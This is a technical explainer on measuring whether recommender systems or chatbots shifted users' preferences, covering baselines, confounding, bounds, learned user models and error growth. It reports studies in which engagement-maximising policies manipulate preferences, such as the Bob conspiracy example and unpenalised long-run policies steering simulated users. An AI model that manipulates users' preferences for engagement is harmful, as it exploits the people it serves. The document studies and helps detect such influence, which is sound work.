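# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for judging whether an AI system shifted its users' preferences

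## What must be known before one can say that a system changed what its users want?

Recommender systems select which posts, videos or products a person sees, and chatbots reply to a person's messages. Either may change what that person wants later, besides serving what they want now. To establish that this happened, an analyst has to compare the preferences of people who used the system with the preferences the same people would have had without it, which nobody can observe.

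Analysts fill the gap with assumptions. Sensitivity analysis means weakening those assumptions by stated amounts and recalculating the answer; bounds are the lowest and highest answers that remain possible. Researchers developed both techniques mainly in econometrics and epidemiology, where they often have to judge the effect of a treatment or a training scheme from records of who happened to receive it.

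### The parts of the comparison

A *preference state* is the hidden quantity that describes what a user wants at a given moment. It can be a yes or no, such as whether the person strongly favours one side of a dispute, or a long list of numbers. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a study with simulated users, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe each user and each item with a list of numbers. The better the two lists match, the more the user values the item.

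Platforms can record clicks, purchases and replies but not a user's preference state, so the analyst needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links preference states to observable choices. In the rule that Carroll and colleagues used, the probability of picking an item rises exponentially with its fit to the user's preferences, and also rises with how common the item is among those on offer. Someone on a one-sided feed will therefore click mostly on one-sided items even without preferring them. An analyst whose choice model ignored what was on offer would wrongly attribute those clicks to the user's preferences.

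A *dynamics model* is a learned rule that gives the probability of each next preference state, given the user's current state and what the system shows. Analysts can train one on past interactions. The system's *policy* is its rule for deciding what to show or say to a user.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, combine these parts in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard machine-learning model of step-by-step decisions, has states, actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. In the dynamic-reward version, the human's reward function depends on a parameter θ, which is part of the state. The transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next outside state s and the next θ, given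 their current values and the AI's action a, so the AI's actions can change the human's reward function. θ covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. In the paper's running example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the scores he gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume the transition rule is known and concede that in practice it would have to be learned.

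Whoever claims that a system influenced a person must also answer the question "relative to what?", as Carroll and colleagues put it. The *baseline* is the course of preferences against which the analyst measures a shift. Write π for the policy under examination and π₀ for the baseline policy. The *induced shift* at time t is then the difference between two expected preference states:

Δₜ = E[θₜ | π] − E[θₜ | π₀]

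*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses almost the same expression, but replaces the minus sign with a general measure of distance so that it also works for preferences with many dimensions. If π is the policy that the platform ran, its users' behaviour is at least evidence about E[θₜ | π]. The other expectation is about the preferences the same people would have had if they had seen something else.

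Averages can miss changes in individual users' preferences. A feed that drove half its users toward one pole and half toward the other might leave the expected state unchanged, and Δₜ would then be zero. The dynamic-reward paper uses a stricter definition of influence, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences of preference states and counts any difference from the baseline. Under that definition, the feed would have influenced its users.

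Even a large and well-established shift is not in itself manipulation, and Δₜ does not show what would make it manipulative. The paper that introduced the dynamic-reward formalism mentions educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be to influence their users. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

### An example with 10,000 users

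In a hypothetical case, 10,000 users of a platform start out neutral on some topic. For a month, 5,000 of them see a one-sided feed and the other 5,000 see a mixed one. At the end of the month, 2,000 people in the one-sided group (40%) and 1,000 in the mixed group (20%) hold a strong preference. The raw difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. We assume for now that the choice model behind these shares made no mistakes, so the shares are correct. The comparison is still complicated because the platform assigned the feeds partly on signals that nobody logged, perhaps the outside link a user arrived through or a pause over a headline.

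With the mixed feed as the baseline, did the one-sided feed shift preferences by 20 points? Let q be the share of the one-sided group who would have held a strong preference after a month of the mixed feed. Then

40% − 20% = (40% − q) + (q − 20%)

40% − q is the shift that the feed caused in the people who saw it, and q − 20% is the gap that would have opened between the two groups anyway. If a coin toss had decided who got which feed, the groups would be alike apart from chance, q would be close to 20%, and the feed would account for nearly all of the difference. But the unlogged signals may have picked out people who were already forming a strong opinion. The feed caused only half of the difference if q is 30%, and none of it if q is 40%. The signals may instead have picked out people who are unusually hard to interest, in which case q is below 20% and the feed's effect was larger than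 the raw difference of 20 percentage points.

Knowing that everybody began neutral does not help much, because two people who are equally neutral in March can differ in whether they will still be neutral in April. The average shift over all 10,000 users also depends on a second unknown, the share of the mixed group who would have formed a strong preference on the one-sided feed.

A different baseline gives a different answer from the same data. In their simulation study, Carroll and colleagues tried two. The first was the users' initial preferences. In the example nobody has a strong preference at the start, so by this measure the one-sided feed shifted its group by 40 points and the mixed feed shifted its group by 20. The analyst can observe this baseline, but using it attributes to the feed the effects of everything else that happened in the month, such as an election, and Carroll and colleagues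 call it very crude. Their second baseline was how preferences changed under a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. Kanwal and Tran add that the right comparison depends on context, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

Occasionally an experiment approximates a world without the system. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook read less news, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. That study tested the effect of the platform as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of one ranking policy against another.

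### Why more data cure only one of three doubts

The 20 points may be wrong because there are too few data, a hidden cause affects both the feed and the preference, or the model used to infer preferences from behaviour is false.

Adding users to the example would narrow the confidence interval but leave q just as uncertain, because each additional user adds one recorded outcome and one missing one. With 5,000 users in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw difference runs from about 18 to 22 points. With a million users, it would be less than half a point wide, but it would still surround the raw difference of 20 points, which may differ from the induced shift.

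Econometricians separate problems of identification from problems of statistical inference. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the separation to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the analyst knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and asking what remains undetermined. Whatever remains is a problem of identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes the distinction as "what" one can learn from data versus "how" to learn it. Manski writes that only better data, not more data of the same kind, can reduce an identification problem. Suppose a platform stored an item it could have shown a user alongside the one it did show, with their relative probabilities. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*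 (2026) proves that such a log can identify certain average effects of content even when hidden causes drive both the users' preferences and the pair of items.

An *unobserved confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both what the system showed a user and how that user's preferences developed. Suppose people who drink more Champagne live longer, but among people with the same income, those who drink more die sooner. An analyst without income data would get the direction of the effect wrong.

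A recommender's own logs can be confounded too, although in principle they need not be, because software made every choice and every reason for a choice was at some moment inside a computer. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Champagne illustration, shows how ordinary engineering introduces the problem. In its example, a team runs a recommender for a day on two kinds of user data, decides that the second kind is not worth the trouble, and retrains the model on that day's log using only the first. The discarded data had influenced both what people saw and what they clicked, so the new model misjudges the effect of its own recommendations. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell the next day and recovered once the team was training on logs from the simpler system. When two versions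 of a recommender ran side by side and learned from a common log, the damage lasted throughout the test.

These were clicks in a simulation. The most telling evidence about real users comes from advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) checked whether statistical adjustment of non-experimental data could reproduce the lift measured in randomised experiments at Facebook, where lift is the percentage by which an ad raises an outcome. The paper covers 663 large experiments and uses over 5,000 recorded features per user, more than most advertisers see.

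| Stage of the outcome on the way to a purchase | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Late | 6% | 62 percentage points |

The errors were several times as large as the effects. Gordon and colleagues conclude that such methods may not work until platforms log the features of individual ad auctions. Responses to ads are not preference states, so the size of these errors can't be carried over to preferences. But a slow change in what people want, which the analyst cannot observe directly, is probably no easier to recover from the same kind of log.

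A wrong model is a separate problem, and assigning the feeds at random would not remove it. Suppose that users of the one-sided feed click on one-sided items increasingly often over the month. Their preferences may have changed, or they may have kept the same preferences and learned that the rest of the feed was poor. If both explanations predict the same clicks, more click data will not distinguish them, and an analyst who has assumed the wrong one will get an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Some wrong models can be detected by comparing their predictions with observed choices. In the simulations of Carroll and colleagues, a badly specified choice model also predicted choices less accurately. This test catches only errors that affect the predicted choices.

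### Ranges in place of single numbers

A quantity is *point-identified* if unlimited data plus the stated assumptions would fix it to one value. Assuming that the feeds in the example were as good as random means setting q equal to the mixed group's share. The induced shift is then point-identified, and its estimate is 20 points. Manski regards assumptions of this type as highly credible in an ideal randomised experiment, where everyone complies and nobody drops out, but rarely credible for data from passive observation.

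Without that assumption, many values of q fit the same records. The *identified set* contains all values of a quantity that are compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, and its ends are the bounds. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains the idea with a survey of homeless people. Interviewers return after six months to find out who has a home, but they can locate only some of the original group. Any share of the people they cannot locate, from none to all, may have found a home, so the share for the whole group is known only within a range. That range is narrower than 0 to 100 percent because the survey records the housing of the people they did locate. For this reason Molinari insists that identification is not all or nothing.

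An analyst can choose a position between assuming that there are no hidden causes and assuming nothing about them by setting a *sensitivity parameter*, which is the largest violation of an assumption that the analyst allows. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) uses a parameter that caps the proportion of the population for which the assumption may fail. With a cap of 5%, the true proportion may be anything from zero to 5%. For the two feeds, a cap of zero would give the single figure of 20 points, and raising the cap can only widen the identified set or leave it unchanged. Other methods cap the strength of the hidden cause instead of the number of people it affects.

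An analyst can start from either end of this scale. Sensitivity analysis, as Molinari describes it, starts with a full model that yields one number and then relaxes the doubtful assumptions. Partial identification starts with the data and almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one by one to see how much each narrows the set of possible values.

The long-standing complaint about bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but had lost enthusiasm for it by 1977 because the resulting errors were so large. Manski answers that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data and the credible assumptions settle, and that narrowing it with an assumption nobody believes is no improvement. This is persuasive for reporting what is known, but a regulator who must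 decide whether to act on the 20 points still needs to judge which assumptions are reasonable.

No published study appears to have put bounds of this kind on a preference shift caused by a deployed AI system. The nearest work trains recommenders with a cap on hidden confounding to improve recommendations. *PUID* (2026) objects to one such method, the Robust Deconfounder, because existing versions apply the same cap to every pairing of user and item. Hidden confounding can be stronger where few attributes are recorded, so a single cap will be too low for users with sparse records and too high for users with detailed ones. The same objection would apply to a single cap for all 10,000 users in the example.

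## How is a shift estimated with a learned user model, and how accurate was the estimate when the truth was known?

An analyst can estimate how a feed will change people's preferences before anyone sees it by training a model of the users and testing the feed on that model. Carroll and colleagues presented a method of this kind at a machine-learning conference in July 2022. It learns how preferences change by using records that platforms already keep, namely the slates (the sets of items shown together) and what each user chose from them. Earlier simulation studies of preference shifts had assumed the whole model of how preferences change.

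### From logged choices to simulated preferences

A neural network receives a user's past slates and choices and outputs a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the user's preference state θ at the next step. Since the log contains no preference states, the choice model turns this belief into a prediction that the log can check:

P(choice | history, slate) = Σ P(choice | θ, slate) × P(θ | history)

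The sum runs over all possible preference states. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a user mainly wants politics and a 30% chance that the user mainly wants sport. Under the choice model, the first kind of user picks the political item from the next slate with probability 0.8 and the second kind with probability 0.2. The predicted probability of a political choice is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the user picks politics, training adjusts the network to make that choice more probable. Over thousands of histories, the network learns how preferences tend to move after particular slates, without anyone specifying the rule.

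To estimate the effect of a new policy, the analyst has the policy produce a slate, samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, and adds both to the user's history as if they had happened. The network then outputs a new belief based on the longer history. The analyst repeats this up to the chosen horizon, simulates many futures this way, and averages the beliefs. Errors can build up because each simulated choice becomes an input to the next prediction.

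Simulating forward from today misses any shift that the old policy has already caused. To account for this, Carroll and colleagues add a network that infers a user's initial preferences from later choices. Another network then predicts how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been in place from the start. In the example of the 10,000 users, this means predicting what the people on the one-sided feed would have come to want on the mixed one. The first network doesn't recover the rest of a user's internal state, such as what the user expects the feed to show next. Those other parts may also affect how preferences develop.

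### Measuring the shift and penalising it

The method uses the two baselines already introduced, initial preferences and preferences under a random recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the second baseline natural preference shifts. It is meant to approximate an ideal in which users could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody has data on such users, but random slates at least remove the influence of a policy optimized for some objective.

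To compare two courses of preferences, the method asks how much the user would have valued the same items under each. If x·θ is the value of item x to a user with preferences θ, then

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·θₜ − xₜ·θₜ′]

where xₜ is the item chosen under the policy at step t, θₜ the preferences the policy produced and θₜ′ the baseline preferences. If the chosen items are worth 7 in total to the user as they now are, and would have been worth 1 to the user as they would otherwise have been, D is 6. Although the paper calls it a distance, D can be negative, which happens when the items suit the baseline preferences better than the actual ones. It also ignores any change in preferences that leaves the value of the chosen items the same.

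The penalised objective subtracts both versions of D from engagement. Write R for the total value of the chosen items under current preferences, R₀ for their value under initial preferences and Rₙ for their value under natural ones. With penalty weights w₁ and w₂, the system maximises

R − w₁(R − R₀) − w₂(R − Rₙ) = (1 − w₁ − w₂)R + w₁R₀ + w₂Rₙ

In the experiments the three terms had equal weight, so the system in effect maximised R + R₀ + Rₙ. A policy scores well if its items would please users with their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed on a random feed. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging over what a preference change is worth. They accept that it will also penalise harmless changes, since two baselines cannot cover every acceptable way for preferences to develop.

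### A test in which the true preferences were known

Nobody can check such estimates against the preference states of real people, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the people as well. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle divided into 36 bins. The simulated users followed rules adapted from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to want. Each user expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and drifted towards preferences that those expected slates would satisfy.

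All users started with preferences near 130 degrees. Their choices were less random when their preferences were around 80 degrees, and even less random around 270, so by design a system could gain engagement by manipulating users' preferences toward those angles. The network was trained on 7,500 of 10,000 ten-step trajectories. On the remaining 2,500, it predicted next-step preferences about as well as exact inference using the users' true rules.

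The penalty worked when the policies could train on the simulated users directly. An unpenalised policy that planned over the long run reached an engagement of 7.49, but the same items would have been worth −0.08 under users' initial preferences and −1.09 under their natural ones. A short-sighted policy, which maximised only the next step, scored 5.71 for engagement, 1.99 under initial preferences and 2.01 under natural ones. The penalised long-run policy scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30% lower than under the unpenalised long-run policy.

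A real platform would have to calculate these scores with the learned model. The table compares the true values with the model's estimates for four long-run policies, two trained on the simulated users and two trained on the learned model. The summed scores are published, and the shifts are calculated by subtracting the published baseline scores from engagement.

| Policy | Summed score, true | Summed score, estimated | Shift from initial preferences, true | Shift from initial preferences, estimated | Shift from natural preferences, true | Shift from natural preferences, estimated |
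|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 7.57 | 4.30 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalised, trained on the users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −0.93 | −0.15 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 7.64 | 7.29 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.13 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

In both pairs the model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, as Carroll and colleagues stress, but it greatly underestimated the gap between them. For the policies trained on the users, the true gap in summed score was 9.72 and the estimated gap was 5.96, about 39% too small. For those trained on the model, the gaps were 12.16 and 7.98, so the estimate was 34% too small. Both times the errors made the manipulative policy look better than it was, and the worst of the four policies had an estimated score more than twice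 its true score. Of the two penalised policies, the one trained on the users had a slightly higher true score, but the one trained on the model had a slightly higher estimated score.

The summed score combines engagement with the shift, and the estimates of the shift alone were less accurate. For the unpenalised policy trained on the users, the model underestimated the shift from natural preferences by 59%. A regulator with a limit of 6 on that shift would have cleared both unpenalised policies based on the estimates. Their estimated shifts were 3.53 and 5.01, but their true shifts both exceeded 8.

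Most of this error came from estimating how much users with natural preferences would have valued the items, which a platform never observes. The model overestimated this value by more than 3 points for both unpenalised policies. In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that their predictions of what would have happened under another policy were somewhat worse than their other predictions. They suggest this was probably because the initial preferences were themselves estimates and the other policy differed from those in the training data.

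### Why real users would be harder

Someone using these estimates to choose between two very different policies would have chosen correctly. But the true gaps were around 10 points, and individual scores were off by up to almost 4. Errors of that size could have reversed the ranking if the true gap had been 2 points.

The logs also made estimation unusually easy. Random draws determined the slates, so there was no hidden confounding. In half of the trajectories, the logging policy showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. This is the slate that the random baseline shows, so about 40% of the training slates matched the baseline's. A platform that has always personalised its feed may have almost no such data.

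Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiment, which they attribute to the shape they imposed on the beliefs, a mixture of smooth humps around a circle. That shape suited the simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. Real preferences may not have such a convenient form, and Carroll and colleagues expect people's beliefs about the world to influence their preferences in ways that would take far more, and more varied, data to learn.

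More recent simulators are larger but have not solved the problem of checking hidden states. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user three changing states, which represent mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the user's self-image. Browsing logs carry no labels for these states, so the method reconstructs them by applying update rules, fixed in advance, to the logged clicks. Zhang and colleagues state that their accuracy score measures agreement within the model, not with independently measured states of real people.

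Researchers can at least check simulated behaviour against real behaviour. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a shopping simulator from 64,729 real sessions on a large Asian platform and compared the simulated effect of a policy change with the result of a live randomised test. Of the simulators they tested, the one trained with their own method came closest to the live result. But the live test measured only what shoppers did. Estimating what they came to want also requires a choice model, which adds error that the live test cannot detect.

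### When the choice model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues assume the choice model because learning it together with the dynamics seemed too hard. To test how much depends on it, they gave their method wrong values for how consistently users choose in different parts of the circle. The preference estimates stayed close to those of exact inference, but got worse as the values became more wrong. Predictions of choices also got worse, so the researchers suggest finding better choice models by comparing their loss, which measures how improbable users' actual choices are under each model.

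But a large error can raise the loss only slightly. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, assume that a user chooses the item with the highest sum of liking and random error, so a choice model amounts to an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Two such models can assign the same probabilities to every choice between two items but different probabilities to a choice among three. In their example, the standard logit model and the exponomial model both give the better of two items an 88.1% chance of being chosen. When a third item is added, the weakest item has a 9.0% chance under the logit model and a 5.3% chance under the exponomial.

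Krause and Oosterhuis simulated 500 users who made up to 500 choices each from slates of four. When the users followed the logit model, the correct model had a loss of 1.184 and the exponomial model 1.188, a difference of 0.3%. But when each model predicted choices from the whole test catalogue, the exponomial's predictions diverged from the truth by 7.952, against 0.028 for the correct model, where 0 is a perfect match. The correct model did have the lower loss, as Carroll and colleagues would expect, but the small difference in loss did not reflect how inaccurate the exponomial's predictions were. Both models still ranked the items almost perfectly. The wrong model might therefore be good enough for an analyst who needs only the order of a user's preferences, but estimating an induced shift requires knowing how much they changed.

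A wrong choice model can make preferences appear to shift when they did not. In a second experiment, Krause and Oosterhuis showed users 25 items alongside very popular alternatives in one dataset and unpopular ones in the other. The users' preferences were the same in both. When users followed the exponomial model and the analyst assumed the logit, the inferred ranks of the 25 items differed by an average of 6.4 places between the datasets. With the correct model, they still differed by 2.0 places. Two feeds usually differ in the alternatives they show alongside an item, because each policy decides which items compete with each other.

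The paper's remedy is to learn the error distribution from the data along with the preferences. This cut the difference in rank to 1.6 and gave good estimates for every simulated kind of user. The method still assumes that the errors for different items are independent and follow the same distribution, and all the tests used synthetic data with many choices per user.

Real people depart from simple choice models in ways this remedy does not cover. In a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants behaved differently depending on what they were told about the algorithm and whether they expected personalised recommendations. In the survey that followed, about 47% clearly reported adapting their behaviour to the algorithms on the platforms they use, 28% said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. If someone starts skipping celebrity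 videos to keep them out of tomorrow's feed, a model that treats every choice as a sign of current liking would record a change of preference, even though the person may enjoy the videos as much as before.

If the choice model is even slightly wrong, there is no useful worst-case limit on how wrong the inferred goals can be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for a person with fixed goals, which an observer infers from the person's actions. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, they construct a true pattern of behaviour that is as close to the model as one likes and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, yet leads the observer to infer badly wrong goals. The construction is contrived, since it alters the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset.

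Their second theorem is more hopeful. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in the goal parameters by at least some amount c, which rules out sudden jumps of the kind the first theorem exploits. Then

expected squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of up to 0.2. In simulations with several kinds of bias, and in a lunar-landing game with a model of 10 human players, better models of behaviour gave better estimates of the goals. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its condition fails may be badly wrong without knowing it. Nobody has established c for users of a recommender. The theorem does not cover goals that change, and it assumes that a correct model of the person, together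 with the data, would determine a single set of goals.

### Different users, identical choices

That last assumption can fail completely. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly among several options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The user learns by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible success rate for each option from current beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw. A biased user learns in the same way but misperceives results, registering a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. If option k succeeds with probability μₖ, the biased user experiences a success rate of

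νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ)

An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates νₖ will behave exactly like the biased user, who only experiences those rates. In one of the paper's examples, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so a biased user facing four options with true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% experiences them as 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. In the proof, both users start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. The results they register then have the same probabilities too, and so do their updated beliefs, their second choices and every later step.

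No method that uses only the choices can tell such a pair of users apart better than chance, however long the record is. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, standard classifiers and an estimate of the best possible rule were each correct about 50% of the time. The theorem requires that the bias not depend on what the user currently believes, that the two users share initial beliefs and a way of choosing, and that the observer see neither the results nor the true success rates. An observer who could see the results would eventually work out which user was which.

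Biechy and colleagues prove this for a bias in perception, and their user can always choose from every option, whereas a recommender's user sees only a slate. The result is still a serious problem for a test based on choice loss. Suppose a user settles on one kind of video. The user may have learned that these videos are good, or may be perceiving poor videos as good. If v is larger than u, the bias reverses the order of the options, and the user comes to favour the worst one. When the two explanations imply the same choices, models built on them have the same loss, so a low loss is not evidence for one over the other.

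An observer can intervene to separate biased from unbiased users when the bias depends on belief. In the paper's model of confirmation bias, users always notice successes, but the surer they are of an option, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. The observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a biased user who is already confident enough keeps choosing it. In one configuration, 260 forced failures guaranteed an error rate of at most 10%, but in simulation 16 rounds were enough to classify 95% of users correctly. When the observer had to wait for the user to pick the option, it took 27 rounds, with about 10 failures for an unbiased user.

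The same intervention cannot always detect the fixed bias in the impossibility theorem. When v is 0, the biased and unbiased users both register every forced failure correctly, so they remain indistinguishable. When v is above 0, forced failures do distinguish them, but the paper does not work out how quickly. It also leaves open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues tested the intervention on simulated users and consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real ones. They also say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and that tests on people should require consent, keep the stakes low and use counter-evidence that participants can verify.

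## How does a small error in the model grow over a long interaction?

Errors build up from step to step, so a dynamics model that is nearly right about a user's next preference state can be badly wrong about the state twenty steps later. The *simulation lemma*, a theorem from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards), limits how large the error can get. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. They were not writing about preferences, but the lemma holds for any process in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, so it applies to preferences if the state includes everything that affects how they develop.

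### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a model gives neutral users a 5% chance of becoming committed at the next step and the true chance is 3%, the two predictions are 0.02 apart. Suppose that the model starts from the right distribution of users and that each of its one-step predictions is within ε of the truth. Then, after H steps,

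distance between predicted and true distributions ≤ Hε

The error grows by at most ε per step. At each step, the model can misplace at most a share ε of the users it has placed in the right state so far, and the users it has already misplaced are already counted in the error. If ε is 0.02, the prediction for step 20 is wrong by at most 40 percentage points, plus any error in the starting distribution.

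The true maximum is lower. As Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the simple count adds a share ε of all users at every step, although only correctly placed users can be newly misplaced. At least 1 − ε of the overlap between prediction and truth survives each step, so the distance is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

which is 33 points in the same case. An error this large is possible. Suppose a model predicts that nobody ever changes, when in fact 2% of neutral users become committed at each step and never go back. After 20 steps, 33% of users are committed and the model still predicts none.

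The original lemma concerns total reward, where errors grow faster. Summing a score between 0 and 1 over H steps can produce an error of up to εH(H − 1)/2, which is 3.8 out of a possible 20 in this case. Doubling the length of the interaction roughly quadruples this maximum error. The same applies to an analyst who measures a shift by summing over steps, as Carroll and colleagues do.

### A chain with two states

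In a small invented example, every user is either neutral or committed. At each step, a neutral user becomes committed with probability 0.05 under the policy in question and 0.03 under the baseline. A committed user returns to neutral with probability 0.02 under both. If a is the probability of becoming committed, b the probability of returning, and nobody is committed at the start, the committed share after t steps is

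a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ]

After 20 steps this gives 54.7% under the policy and 38.5% under the baseline, an induced shift of 16 points.

Suppose the policy's true rate is 0.03, so the model's rate of 0.05 is too high by 0.02. The table compares the resulting error in the committed share with the two limits, in percentage points.

| Steps | Actual error | Lobel and Parr's limit | Simple limit, Hε |
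|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 33 | 40 |
| 50 | 14 | 64 | 100 |
| 100 | 12 | 87 | 200 |

For the first few steps the error grows almost as fast as the lemma allows. It peaks after about 25 steps and then shrinks, because committed users keep returning to neutral and the shares settle at 71% and 60%. The lemma's bound is larger than this error because it has to cover the worst process consistent with ε. An analyst who knows something about how preferences settle or fade can therefore get a much tighter bound, but has to defend that knowledge as a further assumption.

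### Errors outside the logged data

Both limits require ε to hold in the states the new policy brings about. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) notes that training usually controls a model's error only on data from the old policy.

In the chain, suppose that one-sided slates make up 1% of a log, and that a model is exactly right about all other slates but gives one-sided slates a commitment rate of 0.05 instead of the true 0.03. For a policy that shows only one-sided slates, the model's forecast after 20 steps is wrong by 16 points. Its average one-step error on the log is at most 0.0002, which would suggest an error of at most 0.4 points after 20 steps.

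One repair is to add a term for the difference between the two policies. Janner and colleagues replace ε with ε + 2d, where d is the largest total variation distance between the actions the old and new policies would take in the same state. The resulting bound is valid but quickly becomes too loose to be useful. If the policies differ by 0.3, the allowed error is above 0.6 a step, so the total exceeds 100 points at the second step. Taken literally, one of their bounds implies that the model should not be used at all. Their measurements were more encouraging. When they trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on increasingly different policies, the error rose with the difference, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Carroll and colleagues rely on a similar hope, that real logs come from many diverse policies.

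The danger is greater when someone uses the model to choose the policy, because optimisation favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They train the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. In continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method collects new data where the model is weakest, which for a recommender would mean showing real people the feeds whose effects are least understood.

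For preferences there is a further difficulty: since logs contain no preference states, nobody can measure ε directly.

### Errors in the policy and errors in the baseline

An induced shift is the difference between two forecasts, and both can be wrong. If each one-step prediction may be off by 0.02, then under Lobel and Parr's limit each share in the chain could be wrong by up to 33 points after 20 steps, so the shift could be anywhere from −50 to +83 points. Calculating directly from the chain gives narrower ranges. In the table, the commitment rates may be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, and the return rate is correct.

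| Which commitment rate may be wrong | Lowest shift, points | Highest shift, points |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's only | 0 | 27 |
| The baseline's only | 0 | 39 |
| Both, independently | −16 | 51 |
| Both, by the same amount in the same direction | 11 | 23 |

Errors in the baseline matter at least as much as errors in the policy's effect. In this example they matter more, because lowering a rate from 0.03 to 0.01 changes the 20-step share more than raising one from 0.05 to 0.07. Yet platforms usually have less data on the baseline.

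The last two rows allow errors of the same size but lead to different conclusions. If the errors are independent, the policy may have moved people away from commitment, but if they are equal, the policy certainly moved people towards it, because its rate is always 0.02 above the baseline's. With independent errors of even 0.01 each, we can no longer conclude that the policy moved people towards commitment, because both rates could be 0.04.

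Sometimes we have good reason to expect the two policies to share an error. The return rate in the chain, for example, is the same under both. If it could be anything from 0 to 0.04, the policy's share would range from 47% to 64%, but the shift would range only from 14 to 19 points. Computing a separate range for each policy and subtracting one from the other would miss this, because it counts the shared uncertainty twice. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) make the same point about single decisions in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. One of their examples is deciding which patients to test for a disease. If the existing rule and a proposed one would both leave a patient untested, the patient's unknown condition affects the accuracy of both rules equally and cancels out of the comparison.

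Sampling errors behave in a similar way. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) uses logged recommendations to estimate the difference between two policies directly. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If each policy's estimated share has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the shift is 3.2 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and 9.5 points when the correlation is −0.8.

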